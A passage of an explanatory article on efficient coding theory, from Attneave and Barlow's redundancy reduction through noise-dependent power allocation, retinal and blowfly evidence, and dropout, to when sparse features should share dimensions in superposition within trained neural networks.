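# What efficient coding theory predicts about feature dimensions and superposition in trained neural networks

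## What are efficient coding, feature dimensions and superposition?

Efficient coding is the hypothesis that a nervous system represents its inputs in a way that keeps as much useful information as its limits of noise, energy and size allow. It dates from the 1950s and early 1960s, when psychologists and physiologists began to describe the senses in terms from communications engineering. Artificial neural networks have limits too. Each layer turns an input into a list of numbers, the activation vector, whose length (the layer's width, m) is fixed no matter how many properties of the input might be worth representing. Trained networks seem to fit more properties into a layer than it has numbers, and to give some properties more room than others. Efficient coding is one candidate explanation of how that room is divided.

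### Redundancy in the senses

The idea of efficient coding began with an experiment in Attneave (1954), *Some Informational Aspects of Visual Perception*. Attneave divided a drawing of a black ink bottle on the corner of a brown desk against a white wall into 4,000 cells, and had six people guess the colour of each cell in turn. Random guessing would produce about 4,000 errors. The six people made between 13 and 26, mostly at edges and corners, because elsewhere they could predict the next cell from those they had already seen. From this Attneave estimated that the picture contained between 34 and 156 bits, where a bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If the cells had been unrelated, the picture would have contained 6,340 bits. Attneave concluded that a major job of perception is to remove some of this redundancy and describe the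 scene more economically.

Barlow (1961), in *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages*, applied this idea to neurons. He hypothesized that the nervous system recodes messages at each relay on a sensory pathway, reducing their redundancy while losing little information. He treated nerve fibres as noiseless and binary (in a short interval a fibre either fires an impulse or does not) and sought to minimize the average number of impulses. The best code then uses no impulses for the most common input and the most impulses for the rarest.

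Barlow's smallest case has two input fibres, A and B, and two output fibres. Suppose, for illustration, that neither input fires on 80% of occasions, both fire on 12%, only A fires on 7% and only B fires on 1%. Copying the inputs takes an average of 0.32 impulses per occasion. Barlow's rule instead assigns no impulses to "neither", one impulse each to "both" and "only A", on different output fibres, and two impulses to "only B". This takes an average of 0.21 impulses and loses no information, because the four cases still have four distinct outputs. One output fibre now fires exactly when A and B differ, which neither input fibre signals alone.

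### Entropy, mutual information and capacity

The entropy of a variable is the average number of bits needed to report its value, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each possible value. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A property present in 1% of inputs has an entropy of only 0.08 bits, because it is nearly always absent. A hundred independent properties of that kind carry only about 8 bits in total, which makes it plausible that rare properties could share space.

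Mutual information measures how much one variable reveals about another. It is the uncertainty about one variable before observing the other, minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If fair coin tosses are sent over a wire that randomly flips one symbol in ten, the receiver is left with 0.47 of the original 1 bit of uncertainty about each toss, so the mutual information is 0.53 bits. Channel capacity is the largest mutual information that any choice of input statistics can achieve. This wire's capacity is also 0.53 bits per use, because a fair coin is the best input for it. Sending the 1% property over the same wire conveys only about 0.025 bits per use.

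Barlow defined redundancy as the fraction of the capacity that a message leaves unused. For the 1% property on this wire, that is about 95%. In a noiseless system, all of this unused capacity is wasted. On a noisy wire, a sender can use it to reduce errors. If the sender repeats each symbol three times and the receiver takes the majority, the error rate falls from 10% to 2.8%, at a third of the speed.

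The numbers in an activation vector are continuous, so their capacity depends on how finely a later layer can distinguish values. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the bound. If each coordinate runs from −1 to 1 and values must differ by at least half a unit to be distinguishable, a coordinate has at most five usable values, or 2.3 bits. With unlimited precision, a single coordinate could in principle hold any amount of information. The vector's width therefore sets a limit only when the noise, the precision or the kind of decoder (the procedure that reads feature values back from activations) is also specified.

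### What a theory of efficient coding has to specify

Saving impulses and saving neurons can require different codes. In Barlow's model, one fibre that fires half the time carries 1 bit per interval and uses 0.5 impulses on average. Ten fibres that each fire 1.3% of the time carry the same bit with 0.13 impulses. If impulses are more limited than neurons, the efficient code spreads information over many neurons. Barlow even speculated that at the highest level of the brain a single active unit might represent the whole current scene. If neurons are scarce, as dimensions are in a layer of fixed width, the same principle favours packing more information into each one. Barlow's later paper *Redundancy reduction revisited* argues that the original hypothesis was right about the importance of redundancy but put too much weight on compression and on using few neurons.

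Park and Pillow (2026), in *Bayesian efficient coding*, list four ingredients that define an efficient code:

- the statistics of the inputs
- an encoding model, which includes the noise
- a limit on resources
- a loss, meaning a measure of how bad it is to be left with a given uncertainty.

Which code is best can depend on the loss. Park and Pillow compare two codes for the answer to a four-option exam question. The first always narrows the options to two, which conveys 1 bit and gets the answer right half the time. The second picks the right option 80% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other three at random, so it gets more answers right even though it conveys only 0.96 bits. Park and Pillow also reanalysed recordings from a blowfly neuron that had been used for forty years as evidence for information maximisation, and found that a loss that grows with the square root of the error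 fitted the data better.

The other ingredients matter as much. Brinkman, Weber and colleagues (2016), in *How Do Efficient Coding Strategies Depend on Origins of Noise*, showed that the best strategy depends on the stage of a circuit at which noise enters. Koren and Panzeri (2026), in *Design principles for cost functions in optimal sensory coding*, optimised the same simulated network of spiking neurons with and without a penalty on spikes. Both versions tracked the signal about equally well. With the penalty, the variance of the spike counts was close to their mean, as it is in sensory cortex; without it, the variance was about half the mean. *Efficient sensory coding of multidimensional stimuli* points out that, even with a simple linear readout, a penalty on total activity leads to sparse coding, in which few neurons are active at once, while a penalty on redundancy leads to independent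 components analysis, a method that looks for statistically independent signals. Definitions of efficiency also differ. *Neural correlates of sparse coding and dimensionality reduction* uses "efficiency" only for reliable transmission of information and warns against reading it as saving energy, although Barlow's economy of impulses was close to that.

This freedom is a weakness, because a great many codes can pass as optimal if the loss and constraint are chosen after the fact. Artificial networks offer a fairer test than brains in one respect, because the people who train them choose the data, loss and width rather than having to infer them. The noise is harder to specify. Many trained networks have none beyond rounding error, and arguments often treat the errors that features cause one another as the noise instead.

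### Features, directions and interference

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as "the text is French". No definition is fully satisfactory, and in *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three. "Any function of the input" is too broad because it includes "cat plus car", which looks like a mixture of two features. "Any property that humans understand" is too narrow because a network that predicts protein structure may rely on chemistry no one has described. They settled on properties that a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron, though they concede that this definition is slightly circular. A neuron here is one coordinate of the activation vector in a layer where the architecture makes the coordinates special.

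On the usual linear picture, each feature i has a feature direction w_i in activation space, and the network adds the directions up in proportion to the feature values x_i:

h = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + … + x_n w_n

The simplest decoder projects h back onto w_i. If the directions have length one, the result is

w_i · h = x_i + Σ_{j≠i} (w_i · w_j) x_j.

The sum on the right is interference, the error in reading feature i that comes from other active features whose directions overlap with w_i. It is zero when all the directions are at right angles, but m dimensions can contain at most m such directions. When a layer represents n > m features, some directions must overlap, and the features are in superposition if a decoder can still read them.

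Five features can be represented in two dimensions by unit vectors pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon. The dot product is 0.31 between neighbouring vectors and −0.81 between the others. If only one feature is active, at strength 1, reading all five features along their vectors gives 1, 0.31, 0.31, −0.81 and −0.81. A ReLU, a common network operation that replaces negative numbers with zero, removes the two large negative errors. Subtracting a small constant before the ReLU also removes the two positive errors, but it shrinks the correct reading.

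How much can be recovered from a code therefore depends on the decoder. Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case, in which two independent on-or-off features share a single dimension, one written as +1 and the other as −1. The best linear decoder explains exactly half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are. A ReLU decoder explains 95% when each feature is active 5% of the time, and the share approaches 100% as the features get rarer. It fails only when both features are on, because they cancel to zero and no decoder can distinguish that state from both being off.

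Features can overlap with much less interference in high-dimensional spaces than in these small examples. The number of directions that are almost at right angles to each other, within a fixed tolerance, grows exponentially with the width. But a code may still be unusable, because many small overlaps can add up when many features are active together.

### Why a polysemantic neuron proves little

A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated features. Superposition was proposed partly to explain such neurons. If a layer represents more features than it has neurons, some neurons must respond to more than one. But polysemantic neurons don't imply superposition, because they can also appear in a layer with no more features than neurons if the feature directions are rotated away from the neuron axes.

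Suppose two features lie along the two neuron axes, w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (0, 1), so that each neuron carries one feature. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees gives w₁ = (0.71, 0.71) and w₂ = (−0.71, 0.71). If feature 1 has the value 2 and feature 2 the value 1, the neurons' activations are now 0.71 and 2.12. Both neurons are polysemantic, because each activation depends on both features. But the two directions are still at right angles, and projecting onto them returns exactly 2 and 1. The neurons are therefore polysemantic without interference or superposition, because the feature directions simply don't line up with the neuron axes. Neuroscientists face the same ambiguity in cells with mixed selectivity, which respond to combinations of task variables.

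For this reason, Shi and colleagues use a definition that doesn't refer to neurons. A set of features is in superposition if each feature overlaps with another in the set and a single decoder recovers them all to a stated accuracy. Showing that there are more features than dimensions also requires counting the recoverable features. Both checks are easy in a toy model, a small network trained on artificial features, because the experimenter knows the features. In a language model, the experimenter first has to estimate the feature directions, and mistakes in those estimates affect both checks.

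### Three meanings of "how many dimensions"

The first meaning concerns one feature among many. Elhage and colleagues define the feature dimensionality of feature i as

D_i = |w_i|² / Σ_j (ŵ_i · w_j)²,

where ŵ_i is w_i scaled to length one and the sum runs over all features, including i itself. The numerator measures how strongly the layer represents the feature, and the denominator how much all the features together load onto its direction. For directions of length one:

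- A feature at right angles to all others has D = 1/1 = 1.
- Each member of an antipodal pair, two features pointing in opposite directions, has D = 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2.
- Each corner of the pentagon has D = 1/(1 + 2 × 0.095 + 2 × 0.655) = 1/2.5 = 2/5.

The shares need not be equal. If one member of an antipodal pair has length 1 and the other has length 0.5, their dimensionalities are 0.8 and 0.2. The dimensionalities of all features never add up to more than the layer's width, so D_i is a natural way to describe how a layer allocates its dimensions. D_i is a geometric measure and doesn't show how accurately any particular decoder reads the feature.

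A single continuous quantity can take up several dimensions. A compass heading has one degree of freedom, so its intrinsic dimension is 1. As the heading changes, the activation vector traces a curve. *Adaptation Properties Allow Identification of Optimized Neural Codes* (2020) similarly describes a stimulus coded along a one-dimensional path through neural activity. The extrinsic dimension is the number of dimensions the curve spans. If the activation vector represents the heading θ as (cos θ, sin θ), the curve spans two dimensions. Adding cos 2θ and sin 2θ makes it span four, though the intrinsic dimension is still 1. A single theory ought to account for both this case and superposition, in which several features share one dimension.

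The effective dimension is a property of a whole population of neurons. Principal component analysis finds the perpendicular axes along which the population's activity varies most, and the variances along those axes, listed from largest to smallest, are the eigenspectrum. A common formula for the effective dimension divides the square of the summed variances by the sum of their squares. Three equal variances give an effective dimension of 3, while variances of 8, 1 and 1 give about 1.5, because most of the variance lies along one axis.

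These measures can come apart completely. Each code below uses two neurons, and the features are independent with equal variance.

| Code in two neurons | Quantities represented | Feature dimensionality | Effective dimension |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two features at right angles | 2 | 1 each | 2 |
| Two antipodal pairs | 4 | 1/2 each | 2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2/5 each | 2 |
| One compass heading on a circle, all headings equally common | 1 (extrinsic dimension 2) | does not apply | 2 |

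The eigenspectrum alone cannot distinguish the four codes. "High-dimensional" activity in a recording is therefore weak evidence about how many features a network or a brain holds, and anyone making a claim about dimensions needs to specify which of the three they mean.

If efficient coding explains trained networks, it should predict how many dimensions a network uses to represent a quantity, given how much that quantity varies and how much noise there is. It should also predict when features begin to share dimensions, given how rare and how important they are. Finally, it should predict how well the resulting codes withstand noise and deliberate attack, since removing redundancy from a code also removes some of its protection.

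## How does noise decide how many dimensions a signal should get?

In the simplest case with an exact answer, a linear encoder sends several independent quantities to a linear decoder, and the strength of the encoder's outputs is limited. If the quantities are Gaussian (their values follow a bell curve), efficient coding specifies how much of the limited output each one should get. The amount of noise determines which quantities should get none.

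### Dividing power to minimise squared error

The quantities are called components, and component i has variance λ_i. The calculation also covers correlated Gaussian signals, because principal component analysis turns them into independent components. An output unit multiplies component i by a gain g_i, and noise of variance σ² then corrupts the result. The power P_i = g_i²λ_i is the variance of the unit's signal before noise, and the total power across components cannot exceed a fixed budget.

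The best linear decoder leaves component i with a mean squared error of

E_i = λ_i / (1 + P_i/σ²).

With no power, the decoder can only guess the average value, and the error is the full variance λ_i. Power equal to the noise variance halves the error, and three times as much power quarters it. A little more power reduces E_i at the rate λ_iσ²/(P_i + σ²)². In the best allocation this rate is the same for every component that receives power, since otherwise moving power to a component with a higher rate would reduce the total error. Setting the rate to a common value μ/σ² and solving for P_i gives

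P_i = σ²(√(λ_i/μ) − 1), or zero if that is negative.

The constant μ is the value that makes the powers add up to the budget. A component gets a dimension only if its variance exceeds μ.

Suppose a signal has three components with variances 16, 4 and 1, and each is subject to noise of variance 1. If the total power is 1 or less, the largest component gets all of it. Above 1, the second component also gets some. At a total of 4, the powers are 3, 1 and 0, and the errors are 4, 2 and 1. These sum to 7, compared with 9 for an equal split. The third component gets power only when the total exceeds 4. At a total of 11, the powers are 7, 3 and 1, and the total error is 3.5.

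Reducing the noise adds dimensions just as raising the power does, because only the ratio of power to noise matters. If the noise variance rises from 1 to 4, the power needed to use the second component rises from 1 to 4, and the power needed to use the third rises from 4 to 16. A power of 11 is then enough for two dimensions instead of three.

When some components matter more than others, the formula uses w_iλ_i in place of λ_i, where w_i is the weight the loss gives to errors in component i. A component with variance 1 and weight 16 then gets as much power as one with variance 16 and weight 1. In a trained network, it can therefore be optimal to give a dimension to a quantity that barely varies if the loss depends on it strongly.

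In this theory, a component never gets more than one dimension. More power lengthens the component's vector in activation space, but a linear encoder can only write it along a single line. The theory also gives no reason for superposition. If a noiseless layer of width 1 has to represent two components, the best linear code keeps the one with the larger variance and drops the other. With equal variances, sharing the dimension works exactly as well as dropping one component, which is why the linear decoder in Shi and colleagues' smallest example recovered half of each feature. Sharing is better only under other conditions, such as when features are sparse and the decoder is nonlinear.

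### Why maximising information gives a different answer

The information that the same units convey is

I = ½ Σ log₂(1 + P_i/σ²) bits.

The variances λ_i no longer appear. The logarithm has diminishing returns and is the same for every component, so the best allocation gives them equal power. The encoder therefore whitens the signal, amplifying weak components until every output has the same variance.

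The two objectives differ because information depends on the proportion by which error falls. Cutting the squared error from 16 to 8 adds half a bit of information, and so does cutting it from 1 to 0.5, but the first cut reduces squared error by sixteen times as much.

Park and Pillow place maximising information and minimising squared error in one family of objectives. Their loss sums the p-th powers of the standard deviations that remain after decoding. At p = 2 this is the total squared error, as p approaches 0 it becomes equivalent to maximising information, and for very large p only the worst-represented component matters. If every unit has the same noise and every component receives power, the optimal output variance (signal plus noise) is proportional to the input variance λ_i raised to the power p/(p + 2). The exponent is 0 for information and 1/2 for squared error, and it approaches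 1 when only the worst component matters. Doi and Lewicki (2014), in *A Simple Model of Optimal Population Coding for Sensory Systems*, call the squared-error solution half-whitening because it halves the slope of the input variances on a logarithmic scale.

The table applies three objectives to the example above, with a total power of 11.

| Objective | Powers | Information (bits) | Total squared error | Largest single error |
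| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Most information | 3.67, 3.67, 3.67 | 3.33 | 4.50 | 3.43 |
| Smallest total squared error | 7, 3, 1 | 3.00 | 3.50 | 2.00 |
| Smallest worst error | 9.4, 1.6, 0 | 2.38 | 4.08 | 1.54 |

The objectives also lead to different numbers of dimensions. Maximising information uses all three at any power, however small. Minimising squared error uses the third only when power exceeds 4, and minimising the worst error uses it only above 18. So counting the dimensions in a layer can't confirm or refute efficient coding until someone specifies the loss.

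The best allocation similarly depends on the objective when a population of neurons is divided among the values of a single variable. Ganguli and Simoncelli (2012), in *Implicit embedding of prior probabilities in optimally efficient neural populations*, solved for the best arrangement given a fixed number of neurons and a fixed average number of spikes. Suppose one stimulus value is sixteen times as common as another. To maximise information, the population should have sixteen times as many neurons near the more common value, which makes the smallest detectable difference there one sixteenth as large. To minimise the average squared discrimination threshold, it should have only four times as many neurons there, firing at a quarter of the rate of those near the rarer value, which makes the smallest detectable difference half as large.

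Noise also limits how many response levels a single neuron should use. In *Efficient population coding of sensory stimuli*, Shao, Meister and Gjorgjieva (2023) maximised information for spiking neurons with a capped firing rate. They proved that, for a wide class of noise models, the best response curve is a staircase. If the neuron can fire only a few spikes before the stimulus changes, one step is best, and the response indicates only whether the stimulus exceeds a threshold. The best number of steps grows with the maximum expected spike count, much as the best number of components grows with the power budget.

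### Noise that arrives with the signal

Whitening maximises information only if the noise enters after the encoder. If the input is already noisy, amplifying a weak component mostly amplifies noise. Suppose each component in the example has input noise of variance 1. Even with unlimited power, the encoder can then convey at most ½ log₂(1 + λ_i) bits about component i. This limit is 2.04 bits for the largest component and 0.5 for the smallest, yet an equal division gives the smallest a third of the power.

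This reasoning produced one of the early successes of efficient coding. As Park and Pillow recount, Atick and Redlich derived the linear filters that maximise information in a noisy retina. In bright light, the signal is strong relative to the noise, so the filters should whiten the image by suppressing its large, slowly varying components. In dim light, they should average over space and keep only the slowly varying components. Measurements of retinal receptive fields agree with this shift.

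Doi and Lewicki quantified how much ignoring input noise increases error. Their model blurs an image of 121 × 121 pixels as the eye does, adds noise to every pixel, and encodes the result with linear units that can each convey about 1.7 bits. They compared whitening, which ignores the input noise, with the code that minimises squared error, using the best linear decoder for each. When the signal and the pixel noise were equally strong and there was one unit per pixel, whitening left an error of 82.0%, more than the 73.0% error in the noisy image itself. The optimal code left 31.4%, because it encoded no components that noise dominated.

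With one unit per sixteen pixels, the two codes were much closer, at 42.9% and 38.3%. Whitening improved despite having far fewer units, because it no longer had room for the fine, noisy components on which it had wasted capacity before. A narrow layer can therefore look close to optimal simply because its width forces it to discard noisy components.

### Why noise favours redundancy

If m units all send the same component, each with power P and its own independent noise, averaging them reduces the noise variance from σ² to σ²/m, and the error becomes λ/(1 + mP/σ²). When each unit's signal is as strong as its noise, the error is 50% of the component's variance with one unit, 25% with three and 10% with nine. Averaging doesn't reduce noise that the units share.

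Copying a signal across m units reduces the error when the limit applies to each unit separately, as it does when a neuron has a maximum firing rate or an activation has limited precision. If the total power is fixed instead, the copies have to divide it, and the error is the same as for a single unit with all the power.

Copies also use up width. When m units carry one component, the signal varies along a single line in an m-dimensional space. The other m − 1 dimensions contain only noise, which the decoder discards. Those dimensions could have carried other components, so a layer that better protects each component from noise can represent fewer of them.

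Doi, Balcan and Lewicki, in *A Theoretical Analysis of Robust Coding over Noisy Overcomplete Channels*, worked out this trade for units of equal, limited capacity. For two components with variances λ₁ > λ₂, all m units should carry only the larger one until the signal-to-noise ratio of each unit exceeds

(√(λ₁/λ₂) − 1)/m.

Multiplying by m gives the total power, in units of the noise variance, at which the second component starts to be encoded, and this matches the threshold from the allocation formula. In one of their examples, the variances are 1.87 and 0.13, and each unit's signal is as strong as its noise. By their formulas, two units should both carry the larger component, which leaves 38% of the total variance as error. A third unit makes the second dimension worth encoding and reduces the error to 30%. Eight units reduce it to 15%, and their best arrangement is not four copies of the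 best pair. Adding units can therefore make another dimension worth encoding even if no unit becomes more precise.

They then tested the idea on blocks of 8 × 8 pixels from a photograph, with 1 bit of capacity per unit. Independent components analysis and wavelets, two standard image codes that ignore channel noise, each left an error of about a third. A code optimised for the noise left 3.8% with as many units as pixels, and 0.6% with eight times as many. Whitening explains much of the gap. At 1 bit per unit, the signal-to-noise ratio is 3, and a whitened code leaves a quarter of every component's variance as error with the best decoder, or a third with a decoder that just inverts the encoder. The optimal code instead mainly protects the few coarse components that contain most of an image's variance.

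These codes have more units than signals, the reverse of superposition, where features outnumber units. The same tradeoff applies to both, because a noisier layer must use more of its width to protect signals from noise, which leaves less for additional features.

### Dropout as a source of noise

Most artificial networks run almost without noise, but many train with dropout, which sets a random fraction of the neurons to zero on each pass. Marshall and Kirchner (2024), in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, treat this as a noisy channel and ask how much information survives several layers. Let C be a layer's capacity without noise, D the fraction dropped and N the number of dropout layers. If the code has no redundancy, each layer loses a fraction D of whatever reaches it, and after N layers the capacity is about

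C(1 − D)^N.

An error-correcting code includes enough redundancy for the next layer to restore what dropout erased and encode it again. The network then loses capacity only once, so about C(1 − D) remains regardless of the number of layers. With a dropout rate of D = 0.2 and N = 5 layers, the capacity is 0.33C without error correction and 0.8C with it. With D = 0.5, it is 0.03C without error correction and 0.5C with it.

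The second formula is optimistic for a real network. It matches the standard result for a channel whose receiver knows which symbols are missing, but a neuron outputs zero both when dropout silences it and when its feature is absent. Reaching the limit also takes elaborate codes that every layer would have to decode. Simple repetition is much less efficient. With D = 0.2, keeping three copies of each value triples the width and still leaves a 0.8% chance of losing the value in each layer.

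Marshall and Kirchner used dropout to train an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input, and estimated the mutual information between the input and each hidden layer. After training, this information no longer fell exponentially with depth, which shows that training can produce some error correction. The result doesn't show that this correction comes close to the limit.

Noise is another reason to expect polysemantic neurons. To preserve features when dropout removes some neurons, a network has to spread each feature over several of them. If it represents many features this way, most neurons respond to more than one, even without superposition. Dropout also changes the spectrum of a layer's activity, so researchers can look for redundancy there as well.

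### What fly neurons optimise

The best-known test of efficient coding concerns how a single neuron uses its range of responses. In 1981 Simon Laughlin measured how often each level of contrast occurs in natural scenes. He also recorded how large monopolar cells in the blowfly's eye, which respond with graded voltages instead of spikes, react to sudden changes in contrast. A neuron with a fixed range and negligible noise conveys the most information when it uses every response level equally often. Its response curve should therefore follow the cumulative distribution of contrasts, rising steeply where contrasts are common. The curve Laughlin measured looked very similar to this prediction.

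In Park and Pillow's reanalysis, the measured responses fit another code better than the information-maximising one. Over ten response points, the typical deviation was 0.051 of the response range from the information-maximising curve and 0.015 from the curve for the code that suits their square-root loss. The two curves look almost alike, but an information-maximising cell would use all response levels equally, whereas the real cell uses middle levels more often than extreme ones, as a code should if the size of its errors matters. Park and Pillow also cite a separate derivation by Schaffner and colleagues, in which the same code maximises the reward from repeated choices between two options, which makes the square root look less like an arbitrary fit.

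H1, a spiking neuron in the same animal that responds to horizontal motion, gave a very different exponent. Park and Pillow fitted its responses with the loss |error|^p. The best fit had p = 5.75 if they assumed that H1 is optimized for the Gaussian motion used in the experiment, and p = 8.5 if they assumed that it is optimized for motion in which large, sudden movements are more common. They caution that these exponents describe one recording and don't establish the neuron's actual loss.

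*Efficient representation as a design principle for neural coding and computation* (Bialek, de Ruyter van Steveninck and Tishby, 2007) summarises a decade of other experiments on H1, which tested predictions that leave less room for adjustment. The spike trains conveyed at least half of the information that their entropy would allow, even with spikes timed to the millisecond, and efficiency rose when the stimuli were more like natural ones. When the experimenters changed the range of velocities, the neuron rescaled its response curve by the amount that maximised information. It did so almost as fast as possible, given how many samples it needs to detect the change.

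How a code adapts to new stimuli might also reveal its objective. According to *Adaptation Properties Allow Identification of Optimized Neural Codes*, if a code maximises information with no limit on activity, the distribution of its responses should stay the same when the distribution of stimuli changes, as long as responses are measured in steps that are equally easy to discriminate. Under other objectives, the distribution of responses would change with the stimuli. The same test would suit artificial networks, because their designers can retrain them on data with different statistics.

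Bialek and colleagues nevertheless doubt that maximising information is the whole explanation. Shannon's theory values every bit equally, but an animal needs some bits much more than others. They propose that a code should keep the information about the past that best predicts the future, because an action can only affect the future. In terms of the allocation formula, their objection is that the weights w_i matter and information maximisation omits them.

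### What the retina does with noise

The retina is a good place to look for power allocation because it must send its output through a narrow channel. According to *Efficient Temporal Coding in the Early Visual System*, a human eye has about 100 million photoreceptors but only about a million fibres in the optic nerve. These fibres are the axons of retinal ganglion cells, most of which have centre-surround receptive fields. Light in a small central region affects the cell one way, and light around that region has the opposite effect. Subtracting the surround from the centre removes much of what neighbouring pixels have in common.

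Pitkow and Meister (2012) tested the theory directly in *Decorrelation and efficient coding by retinal ganglion cells* and found that the cells' spike trains were less correlated than the visual input. But the receptive fields accounted for only a minor part of the reduction. Most of it came from nonlinear processing, in particular a steep threshold below which a cell doesn't respond. The linear theory therefore predicted the decorrelation but not the mechanism behind most of it. Karamanlis, Khani and colleagues (2024) reported in *Nonlinear receptive fields evoke redundant retinal coding of natural scenes* that nonlinearity can also have the opposite effect.

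In *Closed-loop estimation of retinal network sensitivity reveals signature of efficient coding*, Ferrari, Gardella and colleagues (2016) recorded 60 ganglion cells from a rat while a bar moved back and forth at random. They repeated one 0.9-second trajectory many times, perturbed it in 16 ways, and adjusted the size of each perturbation during the experiment until the cells' responses were enough to distinguish it from the original about 85% of the time. From these data they estimated the cells' sensitivity to movements of every frequency without needing a complete model of the retina.

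The bar's motion had most of its power at low frequencies, so a whitening code should become more sensitive as the frequency rises. The measured sensitivity rose only up to about 4 Hz and then fell. An information-maximising model with noise both before and after the retinal filter produced the same shape, because fast movements reach the filter too weak to be worth amplifying. The model assumes that photoreceptors blur fast movements, so the decline at high frequencies reflects that assumption as well as efficient coding. Even so, the experiment is clear evidence against pure whitening.

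Doi and Lewicki cite an earlier study, led by Doi, which found that the measured transformation from photoreceptors to ganglion cells in the primate retina was on average 80% optimal. But that study's theory did not single out centre-surround receptive fields. This is a general limit of the linear theory, which determines how much power each component gets but not how the units mix the components, because many mixtures give the same total error. It therefore can't predict whether individual neurons should be easy to interpret.

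Something else has to select the receptive fields, and there are several candidates. Karklin and Simoncelli, in *Efficient Coding of Natural Images with a Population of Noisy Linear-Nonlinear Neurons*, optimised filters and response curves together to maximise information about natural images, with noise and a penalty on firing. This produced two groups of centre-surround filters, one responding to light centres and the other to dark ones. The dark-centre cells were more numerous and had smaller filters, as in primates. Without noise, the method produced oriented filters instead, like those of cells in the visual cortex. Doi and Lewicki obtained centre-surround fields from a purely linear model by requiring each unit to read from a small area. Requiring sparse responses produced oriented fields instead, and requiring sparse connections didn't produce centre-surround fields either. Centre-surround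 fields are therefore consistent with noisy efficient coding but don't by themselves show that noise caused them.

Doi and Lewicki's model also makes a prediction that is harder to derive in other ways. Near the centre of gaze, where there is about one ganglion cell per cone, the central region of a receptive field should cover 780% more cones in dim light than in bright light. Far from the centre, where many cones feed each cell, it should cover only 25% more. The existing recordings at different light levels came from cats and rabbits, whose ganglion cells each pool many cones, and showed only small changes, as the model predicts for such cells. When Doi and Lewicki published the prediction, nobody had tested the large change in the primate fovea.

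All of these models simplify heavily. *Adaptation of retinal discriminability to natural scenes* argues that theories of optimal receptive fields have relied on two inaccurate assumptions, that stimuli are Gaussian and that noise is independent.

### A trained network with a bottleneck, and an expanding cortex

Experimenters can add a bottleneck to an artificial network without adding an efficiency objective. Lindsey and colleagues trained convolutional networks to classify images, with a narrow layer near the input to model the optic nerve. When this layer was narrow enough, centre-surround filters appeared before it and oriented filters after it, but when they widened it, oriented filters already appeared in the early layers. *Spatial and Colour Opponency in Anatomically Constrained Deep Networks* (2019) used the same design to study how networks represent colour.

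The result shows that ordinary training for a task can produce a code resembling the retina's when width is limited, which supports the broad idea that limited resources shape representations. But the networks learned to name objects, not to reconstruct images, and the experimenters varied width instead of noise, so the result doesn't test the allocation formula. It also shows that limited width, like noise and short connections, can lead to centre-surround filters.

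The primary visual cortex contains many times more neurons than the optic nerve has fibres. This expansion is harder to reconcile with compression, if the goal is to describe the scene with as few units as possible. Barlow's later doubts about compression fit this anatomy better than his original hypothesis does. One explanation is that the extra neurons reduce the effects of noise. Doi and Lewicki argue in *Sparse Coding of Natural Images Using an Overcomplete Set of Limited Capacity Units* that only redundancy can reduce these effects in a representation, and their model balances removing redundancy against keeping it. If each neuron has a small capacity, adding neurons improves the whole code, just as adding units did for image blocks.

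Saving energy would also favour a larger population, as in Barlow's example of the ten rarely active fibres, so the number of neurons alone isn't enough to tell the two explanations apart. If noise is the reason, many cortical neurons should carry overlapping information, so that losing some does little damage, whereas if energy is the reason, each neuron should be active rarely and carry information that the others don't.

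## When should features share dimensions?

A layer of an artificial network seems to have fewer dimensions than features, the opposite of the visual cortex. Sharing dimensions can be worthwhile if the features are sparse and the decoder is nonlinear, but how many features can share them depends on the decoder and on the precision of the activations.

### Two features in one dimension

If a layer of width 1 receives two independent features, each equal to 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, it could keep feature 1 and drop feature 2. A decoder that always outputs 0 for feature 2 has a squared error of 1 whenever that feature is active, so the expected squared error is p.

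The layer could instead store h = x₁ − x₂ and read the features as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). This encoding uses the +1 and −1 code from Shi and colleagues' smallest example. The decoder errs only when both features are active, which happens with probability p². It then misses both, so the total error is 2p².

Sharing a dimension gives a lower error than dropping one feature when 2p² < p, which means p < 1/2. At p = 0.1 the errors are 0.02 with sharing and 0.1 without. At p = 0.01 they are 0.0002 and 0.01. Sharing has the advantage because it causes errors only when both features are active, rather than every time the dropped feature is active. Sharing also preserves more information. At p = 0.1 the two features together carry 0.94 bits, of which the shared code conveys 0.86 and the code that keeps one feature conveys 0.47.

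The comparison is a little unfair to the code that drops a feature, because its decoder would do better to guess the average, p, than 0. That lowers its error to p(1 − p), and sharing then wins only below p = 1/3. But the decoder of the shared code can also improve its guess when h is 0. With the best decoder for each code, sharing wins at every p except 1/2, where the two codes tie. (Above 1/2, the rare event is a feature's absence.)

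Each feature has variance v = p(1 − p), h has variance 2v, and the covariance between h and x₁ is v. A linear decoder can therefore explain at most half the variance of x₁, since R² = v²/(v × 2v) = 1/2, whatever the value of p. Whenever feature 2 is active, it also changes the linear estimate of feature 1, and only a nonlinearity can suppress that change. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) uses the term non-linear superposition for features that a nonlinear decoder can recover to a stated accuracy but no linear decoder can.

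The threshold for sharing a dimension also depends on the features' importance and correlation. Suppose errors in feature 2 matter a fraction v as much as errors in feature 1. Dropping feature 2 gives an expected loss of vp, and sharing gives (1 + v)p², so sharing is better when v > p/(1 − p). This means that less important features are worth storing when features are sparser. At p = 0.1, feature 2 has to matter more than 1/9 as much as feature 1, and at p = 0.01, more than 1/99 as much.

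If the features are correlated, the shared code's error becomes 2pc, where c is the probability that one feature is active given that the other is. Sharing is therefore better whenever c < 1/2. Two features that never occur together can share a dimension without any error, however common they are. Features that usually occur together should not point in opposite directions, but pointing them in similar directions may help. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) gives the example of "Christmas" and "December", whose interference helps a decoder because each makes the other more likely.

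### How much width the information requires

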